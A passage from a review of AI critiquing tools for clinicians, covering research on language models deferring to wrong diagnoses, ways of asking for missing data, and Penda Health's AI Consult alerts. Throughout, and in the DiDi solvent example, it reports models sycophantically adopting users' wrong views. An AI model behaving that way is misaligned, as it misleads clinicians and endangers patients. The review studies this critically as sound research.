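The strength of the argument mattered for nearly every model, though GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time even for one that no expert would have considered. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning switched to the wrong diagnosis more often when the physician gave supporting findings (45.7% with findings, 16.5% without), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched more often when the physician gave none (42.9% with findings, 73.9% without). Claude's pattern is a practical concern because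 physicians in a hurry tend to type only a diagnosis.

### Deference to clinicians

Models give extra weight to a diagnosis because it comes from a clinician. Fang and colleagues gave seven models the full case, then a wrong diagnosis attributed either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, and models built for medicine were among the worst affected. The two messages also differed in wording, so the team repeated the test on GPT-5 mini and changed only the source. Accuracy was still lower when the source was clinicians, at 64.9% against 71.8% for neighbours.

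*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) found the same effect in five general-purpose models tested on 200 dental radiology cases. Their accuracy fell from 53.5–65.0% with a neutral question to 28.5–44.0% when the prompt attributed a wrong diagnosis to a specialist. The models' stated confidence was no lower when they were wrong, so a physician could not have used it to spot their errors.

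Some deference to the clinician's plan is sensible, since clinicians are right far more often than laypeople. But a critic that defers by default will miss the minority of plans that are wrong.

Most of the models in these studies ran with little or no reasoning. Newer models resist pressure better, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally accepted false claims under pressure in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026). Pressure can also change a model's answer without making it adopt the user's view. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested wrong beliefs held by patients, not clinicians. When the belief was close to the true diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%.

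### A first pass that never sees the plan

The surest remedy is to give the model the case alone in a separate first call and save its list, which avoids the entire 29.8-point loss seen with GPT-4o. This requires one more call and adds some delay, which the software can hide by making the first call while the physician is still writing.

Hiding the clinician's reasoning from the model is harder with real records than with written cases. Lopez and colleagues removed the clinicians' reasoning from their cases, but a hospital chart is full of it. The triage note may say "possible heart attack", and the heparin order reveals the working diagnosis. Software would have to remove such entries without removing findings, and even then the physician's first impression would still affect what they chose to examine and write down.

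The clinician's plan can still sway the model when it compares the two lists, since it must read both. Lopez and colleagues warn that even workflows designed to keep the two analyses independent remain vulnerable. Their experiments do not quite show this, because the model always received the case and the plan together, with only an instruction to keep them apart. Ordinary code could limit the risk by displaying the saved list unedited, so that a diagnosis such as dissection stays visible even if the model omits it from the comparison.

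### More reasoning, repeated runs and a warning about the clinician

More reasoning at run time helped some models. For GPT-5, the loss from a misleading plan shrank from 5.5 points at the lowest reasoning level to 1.7 at the highest. For Qwen3-80B, it fell from 11.7 points to 3.9 when reasoning was on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. Reasoning also costs more and makes the physician wait longer. It may make a model less willing to accept correction, too. The evidence for this comes from GPT-5, but the version without reasoning was a separate chat model, so other differences between the two could explain the result. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that "thinking" models were more accurate overall but could produce reasoning that justified an authority's wrong suggestion.

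Another option is to run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the runs. With 20 runs, this cut the share of harmful steps that were repeated from 58.4% to 21.8% for mild harm, 54.6% to 23.0% for moderate harm, 41.0% to 9.7% for severe harm and 32.1% to 5.3% for steps that could cause death. It also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps from the expert plans, and it multiplies the cost of each case by 20. Voting cannot remove a step that a model repeats in every run, so GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. Lopez and colleagues measured only steps that the clinician had supplied. For a critic, losing the model's own objections is a bigger concern. If a possible dissection came up in only 8 of 20 runs, the filter would delete it, even if it was the most important comment.

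The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the prompt. Lopez and colleagues tried three versions: a statement in the clinician's voice that the clinician was not confident and might have made errors, a description of the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes, and both together. Misleading plans had lowered the scores of GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by 10.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points. With each version, GPT-5 and Gemini recovered the loss, and Claude did at least as well as it had alone. The models still benefited from expert plans. The share of harmful steps that models repeated in most runs fell from 23.2% to 2.8% for mild harm and from 7.7% to 0.5% for severe harm.

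The wording was much less effective against the rarest and worst mistakes. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and for GPT-5 one version raised it from 40.7% to 51.9%. The wording also did little to restore the correct diagnosis to first place for GPT-5 or Gemini.

It is also unclear why the statement of doubt works. It also asked the model to do its own unbiased analysis, so the effect may come from that repeated instruction as much as from the doubt. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models outside medicine and found that they agreed more when the user sounded unsure. The two findings may be compatible, since tentatively asking for approval is different from explicitly warning about errors, but designers should test the exact wording on the model they plan to use. Software that adds the statement automatically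 would also misrepresent physicians who are sure of their plan. Lopez and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to flag their own uncertainty, which is more honest but does nothing about mistakes that clinicians make confidently.

Developers can also adjust a model's internal activations, much as Vennemeyer and colleagues did. In *Gated Activation Steering*, this method made two small models nearly as resistant to being swayed as models ten or more times their size, on questions about ten patient records. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a commercial model cannot use it.

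## How a system asks for missing information

A model that never sees the physician's plan still depends on what is in the patient's record. For the man with tearing chest pain, the most useful fact may be the blood pressure in his left arm, which nobody measured. The software can't infer it from the notes, so it has to ask.

Software can ask a clinician for a fact, for a reason or for a second look:

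| Question for | Example | What the software must know to ask it well |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | "What is the blood pressure in the other arm?" | Which missing data could change the plan |
| A reason | "What rules out a tear in the aorta?" | Which diagnosis or risk the physician may have overlooked |
| Reflection | "What else could this be?" | Nothing about the patient |

A request for a fact is the easiest to answer and check because the reply is usually a number or a yes or no. A request for a reason can show physicians that they have none, as when nothing in the record rules out a tear. But it also reveals most of the answer, and its usefulness depends on whether the system suspects the right diagnosis. The question "What else could this be?" reveals nothing and applies to every patient, so it is easy to build into a system but also easy for physicians to ignore.

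### When a fact is worth asking for

Every patient record is missing something, and a system that asked for all of it would soon cause alert fatigue. A fact is worth asking for only if at least one possible answer would change what the physician does. To check this, the system estimates how far each answer would move the probability of disease and whether that would cross the threshold at which the physician would act.

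Bayes' rule in odds form handles the probability:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient does not. The likelihood ratio is how often an answer occurs in patients with the disease divided by how often it occurs in patients without the disease.

Suppose, for illustration, that the man has a 5% chance of an aortic dissection before anyone measures the blood pressure in his left arm. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio is 6 if the pressures in his arms differ and 0.7 if they do not.

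| Left arm | Odds of dissection | Probability | Scan at a 10% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 5/95 = 0.053 | 5% | No |
| Pressures differ | 0.053 × 6 = 0.316 | 24% | Yes |
| Pressures match | 0.053 × 0.7 = 0.037 | 3.6% | No |

The 10% is a treatment threshold, the probability above which acting does more good than harm. Let *B* be the benefit of scanning a patient who has a dissection and *H* the harm of scanning one who does not, such as radiation and delay. If *p* is the probability of a dissection, scanning is better when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently

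*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold for scanning is 1/10. The physician would not scan without the measurement but would if it showed unequal pressures, so the question is worth asking.

The question helps only when the threshold lies between 3.6% and 24%. If a physician thinks the benefit is 50 times the harm, which is defensible for a disease that kills so often, the threshold falls to about 2%. The physician should then scan immediately, because the probability is 3.6% even if the pressures match, and measuring the arm would only delay the scan. At a threshold of 30%, neither answer would justify a scan. Software should not ask a question if none of its answers could change the action.

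The threshold differs for other actions. A physician might reasonably withhold heparin at a lower probability than the one that justifies a scan, so a critiquing system has to match its question to the decision.

Even a worthwhile question can leave most dissections undetected. The two likelihood ratios imply that the pressures differ in 34% of patients with a dissection and 5.7% of those without. Among 1,000 patients like this man, 50 have a dissection. A physician who scanned only those with unequal pressures would scan 71 patients and find 17 of the 50 dissections.

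Evaluating questions one at a time can also miss useful combinations. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 raises a 5% probability to only 8.7%, which doesn't change the decision at a 10% threshold, but two independent findings of that strength raise it to 14.6%.

Developers can put a version of this rule in a prompt. The prompt in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) tells the model to name any missing information that its recommendation depends on, and to state how that information would change the recommendation. This helps the physician spot a pointless question, though the model may be wrong about the effect of the answer.

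### How well models notice what is missing

By default, models seldom ask for missing information. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a category called context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as detecting that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. In *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran two small models on 200 cases from the test's hard version. GPT-4.1 mini asked a clarifying question in 7.8% of its responses, and GPT-4o mini never did.

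Larger models ask for information when the task requires it, but they stop too early. In the blood-cancer test by Braitsch and colleagues, the models had to request clinical information one item at a time. They averaged 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which held the genetic results that determine the choice of treatment.

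Models that obtained more of the information were more accurate overall (correlation 0.69), but this does not prove that asking more would have helped the others, because better models may both ask more and know more. The test also ended a case early after too many wrong requests, which may have made models cautious about asking. Only 59% of requests produced new information. Others were invalid, were for something not yet available in that round, or had to be redirected to a similar item.

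All 32 models were weakest at weighing alternative diagnoses, where they averaged 43.6%, compared with 66.6% for the diagnosis itself. This is a problem for critiquing systems, because a model that does not properly consider an alternative is unlikely to ask for the fact that would reveal it. The researchers suggest that the weakness comes partly from training mostly on complete cases, which never show anyone gathering information.

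*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same skill in simulated consultations. A model playing the doctor had up to 15 turns to question the patient, order tests or give a diagnosis, while GPT-5 played the patient and returned the test results. The software generated new cases from a database of diseases and symptoms, so the models could not have memorised them. Across 15 models, accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 72.9%. These consultations are tidier than real ones because the simulated patient's answers always fit the disease.

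A critic has an easier task than these simulated doctors because the physician has already gathered most of the data, and the critic only has to find the important gap. But telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which directly prompting models to ask clarifying questions lowered their performance.

### The Siena dialogue prototype

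One group has made questions the main output. Guiducci, Saulle and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogical AI for Cognitive Bias Mitigation in Medical Diagnosis*, describe a "dialogic" framework from the University of Siena and a prototype called DiDi, which runs on GPT-4o. The clinician first uploads the patient's documents. DiDi then asks for the working diagnosis, the clinician's confidence in it from 1 to 10, and the findings that support it. For each later message, a separate step decides which of three roles the model should play:

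- **Framework Coach**, when the clinician asks a question or sounds unsure. It leads the clinician from facts to hypotheses to tests, and asks for supporting evidence if the clinician jumps to a conclusion.
- **Socratic Guide**, when the clinician asks for an analysis. Its prompt allows only questions that make the clinician explain why, and forbids it to supply information.
- **Red Team Partner**, when the clinician states a conclusion. It looks for contradictions in the documents and presses the clinician to justify the diagnosis.

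The team tried DiDi at a surgical centre in Arezzo, Italy, on difficult cases chosen because the evidence conflicted. In one, a physician was completely confident (10 out of 10) that a fall or blow at home had caused a patient's large haematoma, a collection of blood under the skin. ChatGPT called the diagnosis very solid. DiDi asked how a simple injury would explain such severe bleeding and the signs of arterial bleeding on the scan. It also noted that the patient took aspirin and had undergone surgery at the site about 20 days earlier. The question is good because it tests the diagnosis against specific findings. But Guiducci and colleagues call the physician's view only a potential error, so the example doesn't show that DiDi's challenge was right.

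In another case, a 79-year-old patient had a paralysed leg, and the physician suspected Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the peripheral nerves. The body of the paper shows the Socratic Guide asking whether the signs fitted that diagnosis, but in the full transcript in the appendix, DiDi first asked which neurological signs the patient had. The physician listed complete paralysis of one leg and an abnormal foot reflex. DiDi then told the physician that these signs made Guillain-Barré much less likely and pointed to the brain or spinal cord. The useful question was therefore a request for facts, and DiDi then challenged the diagnosis with a direct statement, which the Socratic Guide's prompt did not allow.

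Later the physician mentioned that the patient had long worked as a mechanic and asked whether DiDi could find a correlation. DiDi replied that the literature confirmed a strong correlation with solvent exposure, and that this supported a diagnosis of toxic damage to the spinal cord. This looks more like a model finding support for an idea its user had just suggested than the breakthrough the paper presents. A critic should have asked which solvents the patient had handled, for how long, and whether anything else explained the inflammation.

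The evidence from Arezzo is entirely qualitative. The users were senior clinicians, the team chose the cases to demonstrate the roles, and nobody measured diagnostic accuracy. Each reply took 5 to 10 seconds, which could be too slow for an emergency department. The team plans a randomised trial.

### BODHI and the decision to ask

BODHI, a framework from an international group led from MIT, concentrates on when a model should ask. The model rates its own confidence and the complexity of the case, and the combination determines how it responds:

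| | Model confident | Model unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Routine case | Proceed and monitor | Ask clarifying questions and review |
| Complex case | Stay watchful and consider alternatives | Escalate to a human expert |

According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, if the model's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it can ask for specific tests or patient history that would resolve the uncertainty.

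With BODHI, GPT-4.1 mini asked clarifying questions in 97.3% of its responses, up from 7.8%, and GPT-4o mini in 73.5%, up from none. Overall response quality rose by 16.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini but only 2.2 for GPT-4o mini, so asking many more questions does not guarantee much better advice. *BODHI Framework*, the developers' own page, says models should nearly always ask in these cases. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would refrain from asking when it already had the information it needed, which matters more for a critic in a busy clinic.

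The rule also depends on the model's confidence, which can be a poor guide. In the dental radiology tests of sycophancy, models were no less confident when they were wrong. Confidence also doesn't measure whether more information would change the decision. A model could be unsure which of two viruses caused a cold, even though the answer wouldn't affect treatment, or confident that the man with chest pain is having a heart attack, even though one measurement could change the decision. The threshold calculation would skip the question about the virus and ask for the measurement, while a rule based on confidence could do the opposite.

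No clinicians took part in the BODHI tests. When MIT News reported on the framework, the group was still preparing to introduce it to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system.

### Drawing clinicians into closer engagement

A good question does little good if the clinician doesn't read it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues watched 12 US clinicians work through two complex cases with a language model. In 86% of encounters, they used it to look up facts such as doses and guidelines. In 70%, they scanned the reply for a keyword or number instead of reading it. One clinician admitted to looking only for the part that confirmed the plan.

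The first seven clinicians could use the model however they liked. The other five had to write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and asking a question, and then use it as their prompt. The second group engaged more closely, checking whether the model had understood the main problem and criticising the order of its advice. Writing the note is a way to commit to a plan, and it suits a critiquing system well because clinicians already know how to do it.

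The evidence for this is also qualitative. Different people took part in the two phases, so the five clinicians may simply have been more curious. The percentages come from at most 24 encounters, and nobody scored the decisions.

The clinicians interviewed disliked numerical probabilities, and one said, "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence." Software could therefore run the threshold calculation in the background and display only the resulting recommendation, such as "If the arm pressures differ, scan the aorta before giving heparin."

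In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) asked six spine specialists about software that displays questions beside predictions for treating chronic back pain. One question was whether the patient's age, 47, was relevant, since it was close to a warning threshold of 50. Another was when the patient had previously had surgery, because earlier operations make further surgery less effective.

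The specialists generally did not find the questions very helpful, because they already considered those factors or thought them minor. They saw some use for them as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction. They wanted questions that fitted the case, came at the right time, went beyond standard reasoning, led to something they could do, and took little effort to answer. This evidence also comes from interviews with only a handful of people.

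The team also tried generating questions with a language model, which occasionally produced ones about variables that were not in the data, such as haemoglobin. Fact questions are meant to obtain information missing from the record, so software cannot reject one merely because its subject is missing. It needs a separate check on whether the answer would matter.

### Questions compared with statements

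Most experiments that compare questions with statements come from outside medicine. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) gave 210 people either AI explanations or the same content rephrased as questions. In medicine, this would mean replacing "The diagnosis is Y because of symptom X" with "If a patient has symptom X, must they have Y?" People judged the logical validity of claims more accurately with the questions. This is encouraging, but the participants were not clinicians, and spotting a faulty argument is only part of making a diagnosis.

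*Engaging with AI* (2025) reported less favourable results. AI-generated questions made a decision task feel simpler and lowered trust in the AI, but did not significantly change how accurate people thought the AI was. Lower trust helps only if people distrust wrong advice more than right advice.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs with 290 lay participants, who judged whether a theme was present in a text. One group received a recommendation, and another explored the evidence without one, much as in the evaluative AI that Tim Miller proposed. Performance was the same across designs, but the design affected people's bias. The study measured performance as sensitivity, which is how well a person tells texts with the theme from texts without it, and bias as the decision criterion, which is how readily a person says the theme is present.

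For example, in signal-detection terms, a physician who spots 80% of dissections and wrongly suspects one in 20% of other patients is as good at telling dissections from other conditions as a physician who spots 90% and wrongly suspects 34%. The second physician suspects dissection more readily. A question such as "What rules out a tear in the aorta?" could easily make a physician do the same, and a trial that counted only missed dissections would record the change as an improvement.

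The closest evidence from physicians is a study by Cabitza and colleagues, summarised by Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) in *Questions*. Showing physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy. They valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but greater confidence is not clearly a benefit without a matching gain in accuracy.

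### Checklists, reflection and forced pauses

People were prompting physicians to reflect long before software could. Hartigan and colleagues review the main approaches, and the results are mixed:

| Prompt or training | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to slow down | Residents (physicians in specialist training) | More time spent, no gain in accuracy |
| Slower pace, no interruptions | Emergency physicians and residents | No gain in accuracy |
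| Checklist of biases for reading heart tracings | Residents and cardiology fellows | No overall reduction in errors |
| Memory-aid checklist | Medical students | Better decisions on written cases |
| Training in forcing strategies (rules for when to stop and think analytically) | Medical students | No reduction in errors |
| Training in biases and how to counter them | Mental health professionals diagnosing childhood bipolar disorder | Fewer errors on cases written to provoke them |
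| Reflecting on a first diagnosis, then revising it | Medical students | Minimal gain |
| Deliberate reflection | Residents | Better accuracy on complex cases |
| Deliberate reflection | Medical students | Worse accuracy |

In *Questions*, Fischer and colleagues read the literature more optimistically and call reflection the most effective way to get people to think harder about a decision. Hartigan and colleagues' caution seems justified, because most of the studies were small, took place at a single centre and tested students or residents on written cases. They also note that the residents' gains from reflection may have come from extra time rather than reduced bias. However, the experiments on slowing down suggest that extra time alone does little, so what physicians do with the time probably matters.

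Forced pauses have also had partial success with software. *Questions* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people saw an AI's explanation only after a delay or on request. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw it immediately, but still accepted some.

The surgical safety checklist, the best-known success among checklists, reduced complications and deaths in hospital. Teams use it mostly to confirm specific facts and actions, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics, whereas the checklist for heart tracings prompted physicians to examine their own thinking. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast favours critics that ask for particular facts over those that ask "What else could this be?"

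The difference between residents and students also matters for design. Hartigan and colleagues suggest that reflection may work only for people who already have enough knowledge. Students asked to think again may talk themselves out of a correct diagnosis, so software for them should probably name the alternative diagnosis and explain why it fits.

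## When the system interrupts the clinician

A valid warning helps little if it appears after the clinician has acted, or among so many others that the clinician has stopped reading them. Designers therefore have to decide when the software checks the plan, how serious a problem must be before the software interrupts, and how much effort it takes to dismiss a warning. AI Consult is the best-documented example of this kind of software. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built it for its clinical officers, who treat patients on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officers may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

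### From reminders to a background check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult developed. Most of the team work for Penda or OpenAI, which paid for the study and makes GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult.

In 2019–2020 Penda added rule-based reminders to its electronic record for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though other quality programmes were running at the same time. The rules covered few conditions and left clear gaps in history-taking and diagnosis.

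With the first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, the officer clicked a button during a visit, chose what to get feedback on (the notes, the patient's management or the whole visit), and read the model's reply. Penda's quality team audited 100 replies and rated 85 good or outstanding and 14 neutral, with one case too sparse to judge. Yet officers used the button in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on correct advice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes this to the need to ask for help, which interrupted the conversation with the patient. Officers are also most likely to press a button when they already have doubts, so it helps least with mistakes they are confident about.

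The version of January 2025 checks every visit without waiting for a request.

### One check, from trigger to response

In one case published by Korom and colleagues, an officer saw a 17-month-old with watery diarrhoea. The laboratory found no parasites in the stool. The officer diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites. When the officer left the medications field, the record system sent GPT-4o everything entered so far except details that identified the patient. The system also does this when an officer leaves the earlier fields for the chief complaint, clinical notes, tests or diagnosis.

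Each kind of check has its own prompt. The treatment prompt describes the setting, defines three colours and gives an example of each. It also includes local guidance, such as that nitrofurantoin is a first choice for urinary infections in Kenya and that treatment should not start with cotrimoxazole, because of that drug's role in tuberculosis care. It notes that Zefcolin, which sounds like an antibiotic, is a cough syrup.

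The model must return exactly one colour, a reason and a suggested action. In this case it returned red. Its reason was that the child had no parasitic infection to justify metronidazole. It advised stopping the drug and continuing with fluids, and the officer removed the metronidazole.

| Colour | Meaning in the treatment prompt | What appears | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | The plan is complete and follows the guidelines | A tick | Nothing |
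| Yellow | The plan is mostly sound, but a drug is a second choice or of doubtful value | A ringing bell | Nothing; opening it is optional |
| Red | The plan could do serious harm, for example through a wrong dose or a missing essential treatment | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before continuing |

The officer must look at a red pop-up but can acknowledge it and leave the plan unchanged. If the officer changes the plan, the check runs again.

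This is mainly analytical critique. The prompts ask GPT-4o to judge the officer's diagnosis or treatment against the record, and never to work out its own answer first. That saves time, but GPT-4o then reads the plan together with the case, and plans presented this way swayed it strongly in tests by Lopez and colleagues. Those tests measured lists of diagnoses rather than verdicts on a plan, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

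Another published case shows what this kind of check can miss. The officer diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. AI Consult returned red because a blood test showed anaemia that the officer had not listed, and the officer added it. But the comment did not question the tonsillitis, although the test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause, was negative. The diagnosis prompt tells the model to return red for unlisted anaemia and doesn't mention negative throat tests. The model seems to have behaved much like a rule-based critic, finding the mistake its builders had described.

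Each check also starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of its earlier advice. One officer complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management", as one would expect from this design. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a later version with the model's temperature set to 0.1 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Temperature controls how random the model's wording is, so a low setting makes replies to identical notes more consistent, but the notes change during the visit.

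### Choosing the moment

Penda first considered running the check only when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy, because the notes would be fuller by then and there would be few interruptions. In testing, the check came too late. The officer had usually already explained the next steps to the patient and was uncomfortable taking them back. TraumaTIQ could use the delay between an order and its execution, but in a small clinic the plan becomes hard to change as soon as the patient hears it.

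Checking at each field solves this but gives the model less information, so the prompt for the clinical notes tells it not to flag missing laboratory results, because the tests usually haven't been done at that stage.

The new trigger also caused a bug. If an officer acknowledged a red alert about the vital signs while partway through writing the clinical notes, the software treated the click as leaving the notes field and sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model could then return another red alert, and acknowledging that one would send the notes again. The engineers found the loop in testing and stopped counting an acknowledgement as a trigger.

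Speed matters as much as the trigger. Penda chose a fast model over slower reasoning models. In the first month of use, staff who sat in on consultations found that replies were arriving late because many clinics were calling the model at once. The engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. The green tick is also there to save time, because without it officers had waited in case a warning was coming.

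A trigger can't help if the officer writes the notes after the visit. Some officers did this, so their patients could be collecting medicines before the software had received the prescription. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which for some was a major change in how they worked.

### Choosing the severity

The first design had only red pop-ups. Many problems were worth mentioning but not worth an interruption, so Penda added yellow.

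Korom and colleagues explain that missing vital signs trigger a red because an officer needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Gaps in the history are treated less strictly. In early tests the model returned red for many missing details. The requests were not unreasonable, but officers would have had to write very different notes to meet them all. The final prompt reserves red for gaps that prevent a safe diagnosis, such as no abdominal examination in a possible appendicitis, and explicitly rules it out for a missing sexual history in a patient with a mild sore throat.

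The difference makes sense. Taking a temperature needs a minute and settles the matter, while a history can always be longer.

The published prompt is less strict about vital signs than that explanation suggests. It calls for red if all of them are missing and yellow if only some are. It also contradicts itself about breathing complaints with no respiratory rate, which one passage makes yellow and another passage and an example make red. A model given both instructions will follow one without reporting the conflict, so someone has to read the prompt closely to find it.

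Other alerts were reasonable in principle but useless in Penda's Nairobi clinics. OpenAI describes early alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Officers' feedback also helped Penda stop the tool from prompting for tests that its clinics do not offer.

Under these definitions, the invented man with tearing chest pain would probably get a yellow at first, because the vital-signs prompt assigns yellow to worrying complaints, such as chest pain, without clearly alarming measurements. Since one blood pressure reading is on file, the system might not flag the missing left-arm reading. The heparin order could trigger a red, because the treatment prompt lists known contraindications, but only if the model identifies a possible dissection. No fixed definition can guarantee that it will.

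### How many alerts are right

Sensitivity is the share of faulty plans that the software flags, and specificity is the share of sound plans that it does not flag. A clinician cannot judge from these figures alone how likely an alert is to be right, because that also depends on how common errors are.

Let *e* be the share of visits with an error, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. Out of *N* visits, *eN* contain an error and the software flags *s* × *eN* of them. The other (1 − *e*)*N* are sound, and it wrongly flags (1 − *c*) × (1 − *e*)*N*. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts cancels *N*:

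share of alerts that are right = *se* / [*se* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*)]

| Visits with an error | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts per 1,000 visits | False alerts per 1,000 visits | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 98% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 5% | 100% | 90% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| 35% | 80% | 90% | 280 | 65 | 81% |

When errors are rare, specificity matters most, because nearly all visits are error-free and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alerts. If a system catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of error-free visits, 30% of its alerts are correct. Catching every error would raise that share only to 34%, while cutting false alarms to 2% of error-free visits would raise it to 68%.

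The last row is closer to Penda's situation. Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult cut diagnostic errors by 16% in relative terms, or one error for every 18.1 visits. One in 18.1 is 5.5 percentage points, which is 16% of about 35, so reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits without the tool. The same calculation gives 57% for treatment errors. The reviewers judged brief notes strictly, but these rates explain how a tool can interrupt often and still raise valid concerns. Among officers who did not see the alerts, the first check in at least one category would have been red in 45–50% of visits.

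Korom and colleagues also compared the final colour of each check with the physicians' verdict. They found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended red for diagnosis, 35.3% of those that ended yellow and 20.5% of those that ended green. The colours were informative, but by this measure a red was correct less than half the time.

The 46.2% probably understates how good the red alerts were. When an officer corrected a mistake, the alert turned yellow or green, so the most convincing red alerts were not counted. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which diagnoses were wrong (kappa 0.23). In the later trial, an expert panel judged the advice in 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, although advice can be appropriate even when the plan contains no serious error.

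Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told the reporter that the recommendations were rarely wrong but helpful only about half the time.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians often override conventional drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts on average. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where the software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered for inpatients, and clinicians overrode 95% of all alerts.

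Many of those overrides are good decisions. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) found that only 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Other overrides can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found that clinicians in US primary care overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, even after the least important ones had been screened out. Experts judged about a third of a sample of these overrides inappropriate, with risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode most, so the typical share of inappropriate overrides may be lower. All five studies in Poly's review that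 looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

Clinicians override narrower alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning that appears only when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. Nearly all the overrides involved patients who had taken such a drug before. The override rate was 60% for those patients and works out to about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians seem to have considered patients' past use of these drugs, which the alert did not take into account.

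Many systems ask for a reason before they accept an override. Clinicians usually answer that they will monitor the patient or that the patient has tolerated the drug before. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), which covered two Saudi hospitals, the most common reason was "Will monitor as recommended", at 33%. Choosing it takes one click and commits the clinician to monitoring that the software may never check. In the same study, 37.7% of cases had no reason on file.

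Evidence that requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert prevents errors is limited. The 2005 review by Kawamoto and colleagues found some experimental support for it, but all 23 studies in Poly's review were observational, so they cannot establish whether it works. They do show that the reasons are useful to the people who maintain the software. For example, if clinicians keep writing that patients have tolerated a drug, the alert should take past prescriptions into account.

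AI Consult only requires officers to acknowledge an alert, but they can also respond by adding to the notes, which are included in the next check. This does not always work. One officer reported getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. An officer can also clear a warning about a missing examination by typing a normal result without examining the patient.

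### Interrupting less or missing more

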